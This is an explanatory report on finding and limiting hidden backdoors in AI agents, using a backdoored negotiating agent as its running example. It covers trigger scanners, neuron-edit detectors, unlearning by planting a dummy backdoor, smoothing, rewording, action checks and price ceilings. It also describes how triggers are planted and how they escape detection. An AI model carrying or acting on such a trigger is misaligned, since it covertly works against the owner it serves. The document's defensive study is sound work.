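First, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has the model continue the text. It repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses each token. Backdoored models often write out parts of their training examples, including poisoned ones that contain the trigger.

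Next, the scanner looks for fragments that recur in this text, with a method biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. This replaces the 3 × 10²³ possible phrases with a much shorter list.

The third step puts each fragment in front of some ordinary questions and measures three things:

- **Attention.** A language model calculates how much each token draws on the tokens before it. With a real trigger, the words of the question draw very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately.
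- **Entropy.** This measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If two tokens each have a 50% probability, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 99%, it falls to 0.06. A trigger that leads to a fixed reply makes the model much more certain.
- **Divergence.** The scanner checks how probable the model's normal answer still is. A trigger makes it much less probable.

The scanner combines these into a single score and keeps the ten fragments that look most like triggers. It then tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour.

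Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two backdoors from the sleeper-agent experiments. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to give the hostile reply and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Two earlier detectors did worse on the same kinds of backdoored models, even though the researchers gave one of them the exact hostile sentence to look for.

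When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger either was not among the recurring fragments or did not make the final ten. In one model backdoored to write insecure code, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. Finding such a phrase is as good a reason to reject a model as finding the planted trigger.

To adapt the scanner to a negotiator, the inspector would mainly need to change the last step so that it compared prices. Detecting a concession of 2 would take about 240 runs per candidate, so even ten candidates would require about 2,400. The third step might work less well, because a negotiator can concede in many ways. The signs of a trigger were already weaker for insecure code than for the fixed hostile sentence.

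The models in these tests had at most 14 billion parameters, and all the backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning with a fixed trigger. If a model's loyalty depends on the circumstances of a deal, there may be no single phrase to recover. The search also can't find the signature backdoor from the proofs, since that backdoor can be inserted without training the model on examples.

### Searching for a known kind of harm

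Hughes and colleagues argue that an inspector can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is for. Ordinary models contain countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a request begins with "Respond Spanish:". An inspector who looked for every input that changes a model's behaviour would therefore get many false alarms.

The Microsoft scanner is a partial counterexample, because it finds candidate triggers without knowing the planted behaviour. But its last step uses one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so its designers had particular harms in mind. The owner of an AI negotiator has an advantage, because the harm is a worse deal and at least the price is easy to measure.

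Testers who know what harm a trigger causes may still not find the trigger. Hughes and colleagues used gradients to search for text that would make their backdoored models comply with harmful requests. The search found many ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Another method, which also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the accompanying paper, concludes in its abstract that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

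Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than on an exact string. They assumed that the inspector knows the planted action. Their method finds a change to the model's activations that makes it take this action, then identifies which concepts the change resembles. In a purchasing agent, a change that caused large concessions might resemble the concept of a particular company. The method recovered triggers from simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

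### A detector for edited neurons

Someone with access to a model's files can also plant a backdoor by editing a few of its neurons, without any training. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) demonstrated this and tested defences against it. AI agents built detectors that examine a model's weights without the original for comparison. The detectors flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the unedited ones.

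What an alarm means depends on how many models someone has tampered with. If the tampered share is p, the probability that a flagged model is tampered is

0.914p / (0.914p + 0.097(1 − p)).

The results for 10,000 models are:

| Share tampered | Tampered models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 914 | 873 | 51% |
| 1% | 91 | 960 | 9% |
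| 0.1% | 9 | 969 | 1% |

Nobody knows what share of models contain a hidden trigger. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use this technique. If it is as rare as that suggests, nearly every alarm will be false, and an owner shouldn't accuse a supplier based on one alarm. Running the same detector on the model again may not help, because it could repeat the mistake.

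The detector is more useful for choosing between models. An owner comparing 20 clean negotiators would wrongly reject about two of them, which may not matter much if the others are just as good. If 1% of models have been tampered with, a model that passes has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of them. These figures apply only to edits like those in the test, and the detection rate for other kinds of backdoor could be much lower.

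### Comparing a model with its original

Pogorelec reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told the company's blog that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He thinks reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the originals. Microsoft's security team recommends that companies make this comparison before they start using a model and after every update. Legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas planted neurons tend to involve large changes to a few weights.

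That comparison helps find edited neurons but is much less useful for finding a trigger that a supplier planted by fine-tuning, because the trigger could be part of the same broad changes that taught the agent to bargain. The comparison would show that someone had fine-tuned the model, which the supplier would readily admit.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning may reveal more. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used the passages that activate a neuron most to identify what it responds to, and also identified what it adds to the model's output. In test models with planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours, this comparison helped an auditor find what the training had taught. If fine-tuning had made one neuron in a purchasing agent respond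 strongly to a single seller's name, an inspector would know which name to test first.

Any comparison works only if the original is clean. If the maker of the base model planted the trigger, it will be in both copies, and the comparison will show no difference.

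## Limiting the harm without finding the trigger

An owner who can't find a trigger may still be able to stop it from working or limit the harm it does. The owner can retrain the model, alter messages before the model reads them, or restrict which deals the agent can close.

### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

A known trigger is easier to train away, so an owner can plant a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train the model to ignore that trigger. This training may also disable the supplier's backdoor if both backdoors depend on some of the same weights.

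Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found signs that different triggers can change a model's activations in similar ways. They trained models to comply with harmful requests when either of two triggers appeared, then compared the directions in which the two triggers changed the activations. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0, while two very different triggers, an odd word and a Shakespearean writing style, scored about 0.6 to 0.8. Part of the similarity may arise because both triggers lead to similar replies.

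The defence needed only 200 examples to plant the second backdoor and 200 to remove it. It substantially reduced the unknown backdoor's attack success rate in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. However, it assumes the owner knows what kind of behaviour the supplier planted. The owner of a negotiator can guess that the behaviour is a concession, but not whether it affects price, payment date or warranty.

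In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues studied six models with up to eight backdoors each. Some backdoors made the model switch to French or German, and others changed its capitalisation or mood. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time, in 20 training steps. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one. Training on clean text alone did not suppress it, so the suppression came from unlearning a trigger.

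The transfer was uneven. In all the models, backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", largely survived the removal of the other types. A concession usually has no fixed wording, so a backdoor that triggers one may be easier to suppress this way, but these experiments did not test that kind of backdoor.

### The 115 erasure experiments

In August 2026, Huang and colleagues at ServiceNow and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, reported 115 experiments on agents that use software tools. All the agents ran on Qwen3-8B. Each began with a backdoor that linked a trigger, such as the user's location or language, to a harmful action, such as transferring money. The researchers then planted a second backdoor with a different trigger and action. This step alone had the following effects:

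| Effect on the original backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Agent still recognised the trigger but no longer took the original action | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |
| Unknown, because the second backdoor failed to install | 15 |

Planting the second backdoor therefore erased the original on its own in 56 of the 100 experiments where the second one took hold. In 8 of the 19 cases in the second row, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. That action was also harmful in these experiments, so an owner should not use an agent between the two stages of the defence.

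The original backdoor never fully persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations. An owner who doesn't know which type of trigger the supplier used could try several types in turn, though this would take more training.

Huang and colleagues then trained agents to ignore the second trigger, which removed nearly all the surviving original backdoors. When they taught the agent to carry on with its task, the original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, compared with 14 of 18 when they taught it to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action. In many of these runs, planting the second trigger had already disabled the original backdoor, so the figures don't measure the effect of this training alone.

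Backdoors were harder to remove when the researchers had planted two to four together. Adding another backdoor erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Unlearning the added backdoor still left the original attack success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In a separate test, the researchers assumed that the owner knew one of the original triggers. Unlearning that trigger also disabled the other backdoors in 52 of 60 cases.

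After unlearning, one agent behaved normally when it was given the original trigger, but traces of the trigger remained inside the model. The researchers used a method that shows which words a model's activations favour at each layer, and words related to the trigger were still among the ten most favoured at some intermediate layers. This is a reason for caution, though not proof that the backdoor could return, because backdoors that pirate training had suppressed came back when the models learned to speak normally again.

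These results come from one model and one set of simulated tasks, none of which involved bargaining. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so it can't help someone who rents a negotiator. It would probably not affect the signature backdoor, because ordinary training leaves that backdoor's checking routine unchanged.

An owner can't directly measure whether the defence has worked on an unknown trigger. The owner can partially test it by planting two known backdoors, unlearning only one, and checking whether the other disappears. If the other survives, the supplier's backdoor may well have survived too. If it disappears, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the supplier's backdoor may be more persistent than the owner's.

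Trying to remove a backdoor can also damage a model that has none. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested eight other removal methods on image classifiers with no working backdoor. Seven of them lowered accuracy, by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined most of the classifiers. More clean data helped, with one method's loss falling from 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data to 0.28 points with all of it. The equivalent loss for a negotiator is unknown, so an owner should compare the agent's ordinary deals before and after the removal attempt.

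### Adding noise to an offer

In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an owner can neutralise some of them by changing the input. Suppose a model, h, reads an offer as a list of d numbers and gives it a score from −1 (reject) to 1 (accept). The owner adds random noise to the offer many times and averages the scores. This is called smoothing, and the smoothed model is

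h̃(x) = average of h(x + t),

where t is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

For any two offers x and x′, however the supplier built the model, the smoothed scores satisfy

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) ‖x − x′‖.

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the offers, and e√2 is about 3.84. If σ is 10 and a trigger moves the offer by a distance of 1, the score can change by at most 0.38, which is too little to turn a firm rejection into a firm acceptance.

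Smoothing also blurs differences that matter. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it raises the model's average error by at most

2Lσ√d,

where L is the fastest rate at which the correct score changes as the offer changes. This second guarantee assumes that the correct score changes gradually and that offers are spread evenly over a region. With 100 numbers in each offer and L equal to 0.0005, the added error is at most 0.1.

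If the trigger moves the offer by 10, the first formula limits the change in score to 3.84, which gives no protection because scores can never differ by more than 2. Raising σ to 100 would bring the limit back to 0.38, but the average error could then rise by as much as 1.0. The owner therefore needs to know roughly how far the trigger could move the offer. A supplier who knows how much noise the owner will add can prepare for it.

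Smoothing can also be slow. To estimate the average score to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, the owner would need to run the model about 1,060 times for each offer.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out another weakness of this method. All the noisy copies are close to the original offer, so the average is reliable only if the model evaluates most offers in that range correctly. If the supplier has made the agent favour everything a particular seller offers, it will favour the copies too.

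### Rewording messages and hiding names

Random numbers can't be added to an email. The nearest equivalent is to have software reword the counterparty's messages before the negotiator reads them.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, tested rewording requests to agents that managed files, edited databases or shopped online. Attacks still succeeded 46% to 99% of the time, depending on the task and the model. In a separate test of the file-management task with OpenAI's GPT-4o, they succeeded 61% of the time. The triggers were ordinary words essential to the request, such as "sneaker" in an order for shoes, so rewording could not remove them without changing what the user had asked for.

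The agents in this test also did their own rewording, so the backdoored model read the trigger before anything removed it. An owner would do better to use a separate model from another supplier for this step.

The effect on a negotiator would depend on the trigger:

| Trigger | Rewording the message | Hiding the counterparty's name |
|---|---|---|
| Secret phrase | Likely to remove a phrase that adds nothing to the meaning | No effect |
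| Digital signature | Breaks it if any signed character changes | No effect, unless the signature covers the name |
| Identity marker | Probably leaves the name in place | Removes the name but perhaps not other clues |

These are predictions, since none of the experiments described here tested rewording on a backdoored negotiator.

A summary of the offer would probably drop a phrase like "as our late founder used to say", because it has no bearing on the price, but would be more likely to keep a phrase that described the goods or the delivery. Removing only part of a trigger might not be enough, because some models respond to just part of it.

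Rewording breaks signatures much more easily, but it has to preserve prices, quantities and reference numbers, which could still carry a trigger. The owner could leave out details the agent doesn't need and round figures where precision doesn't matter.

Software could hide identity markers from the agent by replacing each seller's name with a label such as "Seller 14" and restoring the name in the final contract. It would also have to remove addresses, letterheads and email signatures. Unlike a name-swapping test, this method doesn't require the owner to catch the agent favouring anyone. However, a distinctive product could still reveal the seller.

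Hiding names also removes useful information, because a good negotiator might pay more to a seller that always delivers on time. The owner could replace each name with that seller's delivery record, calculated from the owner's own files.

Rewording in a neutral tone might also help by removing some of the warm language that leads even untampered agents to concede too much, but it might remove real clues about how far the seller is willing to move.

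### Checking actions against instructions

Li and colleagues proposed a different defence, ReAgent, which looks for inconsistencies in an agent's behaviour. It first checks whether each action matches the agent's written reasoning. It then has the agent reconstruct the user's request from that reasoning and compares the result with the real request. If a user asked the agent to find a word in a file and the agent also deleted files, at least one check should fail.

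ReAgent worked much better than rewording. In a database task with GPT-3.5, attacks succeeded 98% of the time with rewording and 4% of the time with ReAgent. Across all the tasks and models in the main test, ReAgent let through 2% to 48% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3% to 24% of normal behaviour.

Its main weakness is with harmful choices that still fit the user's instructions, which Li and colleagues found hard to detect. In their example, the user asks for sneakers, and a backdoored agent always buys Adidas instead of comparing brands. This weakness matters a great deal for bargaining, because an agent that accepts 96 when its limit is 100 has also followed its instructions and might correctly reason that the offer is within budget.

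### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands. Soap removes germs you can't see, and washing does no harm if there are none. The equivalent for a model is to get the answer to one question by asking other questions whose answers determine it.

The paper illustrates this with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by n. The program gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find x + y, the owner picks a random number u and calculates

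C(x, +, y) = P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

The two u's cancel, so the result is correct if all three calls to P are correct. Suppose n is 100 and the owner wants 70 + 45 modulo 100, which is 15. If u is 38, the first call gives 70 + 38 = 108, which is 8 modulo 100. The second gives 45 − 38 = 7, and the third gives 8 + 7 = 15. The owner never calls P on the original sum, so an error planted for that input has no effect.

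If the calls fail independently, all three are correct with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. The owner can repeat the calculation with new values of u and take the most common answer. With 101 repetitions, that answer is right about 99% of the time, even though the owner doesn't know which of P's answers were wrong.

A dishonest supplier would choose the errors instead of scattering them at random. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed methods for tasks where the correct answer is close to a linear formula. Suppose a model should price an order at 20 plus 3 per box, so that 10 boxes cost 50, but the supplier has made it answer 95 for 10 boxes. The owner instead asks the model about 40 and 70 boxes and gets 140 and 230. The line through these two points gives the correct price of 50 for 10 boxes.

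With many inputs, the method picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input the owner cares about. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the range of possible inputs, so the supplier can't corrupt most of the chosen points without making the model inaccurate in general. The owner repeats this several times and takes the median of the results.

The method needs only the ability to query the model, so it would work on a rented one. It also makes no security assumption about the model, because the owner can check its general accuracy with a modest number of examples. The assumptions are about the task:

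- For the linear method, the correct answers must be close to a linear formula. There are related methods for polynomials and for some yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees.
- The inputs must follow a known distribution. The proofs use inputs spread evenly over a region.
- Correcting the model must be cheaper than training a new one.

Small errors can also grow. With 100 inputs, the basic linear method guarantees an answer within 1 of the ideal only if most of the model's ordinary answers are accurate to within 0.0005. A refined version reduces this growth, but errors grow far more for polynomials.

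Bargaining as a whole lacks this structure. No known formula gives the right reply to one seller from the right replies in a set of random negotiations, and there may be several good replies. The distribution of all possible conversations is also unknown.

Some parts of a negotiation suit the method better. The fair price of a delivery, for example, might be nearly linear in weight and distance, and an owner could use a corrected estimate of it to judge the agent's deals. But an owner with 4,000 past deals could fit a linear formula to them without the supplier's model. Self-correction is more useful when the owner has little data, because the basic linear method needs correct examples only to check accuracy.

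### Verified training

Another approach, which Goldwasser and colleagues discussed in 2022, is to make the supplier prove that it trained the model honestly. The owner specifies the training program and data, and the supplier returns the model with a mathematical proof that it followed them. The owner can check the proof with much less computing than the training took, and a false proof would almost certainly fail.

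The proof also has to cover the random numbers, since a supplier can plant the random-feature backdoor by changing those alone. There are three ways to prevent this:

- The owner supplies the random numbers.
- The supplier proves that it generated them correctly.
- Several servers generate them together, and at least one of the servers is honest.

For the third method, suppose three servers need a random digit. Each picks a digit and commits to it before seeing the others. If they pick 4, 9 and 1, the sum is 14, and they use the last digit, 4. As long as one server picks at random, the result is random too. Without the commitments, the last server could wait to see the other digits and then pick its own to control the result.

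Proving that the training was done as claimed takes considerably more computing than the training itself. It also suits only an owner who knows exactly how to train the model and is paying just for computing power. Most owners buy a negotiator because they lack that expertise. If the supplier chooses the data, the proof could be valid even if the training examples were poisoned.

A proof also covers only the stages it includes. An owner could verify that a contractor fine-tuned a public model on the owner's 4,000 past deals and nothing else. This would rule out a backdoor the contractor added during fine-tuning, but not one already in the public model.

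### A price ceiling

The remaining defences leave the model alone and limit what it can agree to. In the earlier example, the buyer would pay up to 100, ordinary deals average 80 with a standard deviation of 6, and triggered deals close at 96. Suppose separate software now rejects any contract above 85. A triggered agent can still overpay, but the loss per deal falls from

96 − 80 = 16 to 85 − 80 = 5.

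With 5 triggered deals in 1,000, the total loss falls from 80 units to 25. At $1,000 a unit, the ceiling saves $55,000.

The ceiling also affects honest deals. If ordinary prices follow a normal distribution, about 20% of them are above 85:

| Ceiling | Loss per triggered deal | Ordinary deals above the ceiling, out of 995 |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 12 | 23 |
| 88 | 8 | 91 |
| 85 | 5 | 201 |
| 82 | 2 | 368 |

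Every seller in the example would accept 60, so a firm ceiling need not lose any of these deals. Real sellers have different costs, and some would walk away. The 201 deals above 85 have an average price of about 88.4, so the buyer gains about 11.6 on each. Losing five of them would cost the buyer about 58 units, more than the 55 saved on triggered deals.

Some sellers would lower their price to 85 instead, saving the buyer about 3.4 units each. Overall, the ceiling leaves the buyer better off if fewer than about a quarter of the 201 sellers walk away. Most of that benefit comes from harder bargaining with honest sellers. If triggered deals are rare, protection against a backdoor is a weak reason to set a low ceiling.

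Software outside the agent has to enforce the price ceiling, because a triggered agent may ignore a ceiling that is only in its prompt, or reveal it to the seller. The software should read the price from the contract itself, not from the agent's summary. Even then, sellers may work out the ceiling from rejected contracts and hold out for 85.

### Second quotations and human approval

The owner can lose fewer honest deals by having a person review any deal priced at 85 or more, while the agent closes cheaper deals by itself. In the example, that person would review 201 ordinary deals and 5 triggered ones, which would cost $10,300 at $50 per review. If the reviewer got the triggered deals back to the usual price of 80, the owner would save $80,000.

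A second quote shows the reviewer whether a price is reasonable, even if the reviewer doesn't know which deals involve a trigger. If another seller offers the same goods for 82, the owner can buy there or ask the first seller to match it. The loss is then 2 at most, whatever caused the agent to accept 96. This works less well for custom goods with only one seller, or if the second seller also knows the secret phrase.

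Human approval can easily become a formality. About 98% of the deals in this review pile are honest, so a busy reviewer may get used to approving everything. Requiring a second quotation, or a written reason for paying more than usual, would make it harder to approve deals out of habit.

Price rules also miss concessions on other terms. An agent that can't pay more than 85 could still accept a lower liability cap, a shorter warranty or earlier payment. The owner can set a limit for each important term and require approval for anything outside it. For example, the software could block the agent from accepting a liability cap below $5 million without a lawyer's consent. As the owner limits more terms, a larger share of honest deals will need review.

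A triggered agent can still make concessions just inside every limit, so these rules don't prevent all losses. But they apply equally whether the trigger is a secret phrase, an identity marker or a digital signature, and they work even with a rented model that nobody outside the supplier can inspect. They also limit the damage when a seller with no trigger persuades the agent to agree to 96.
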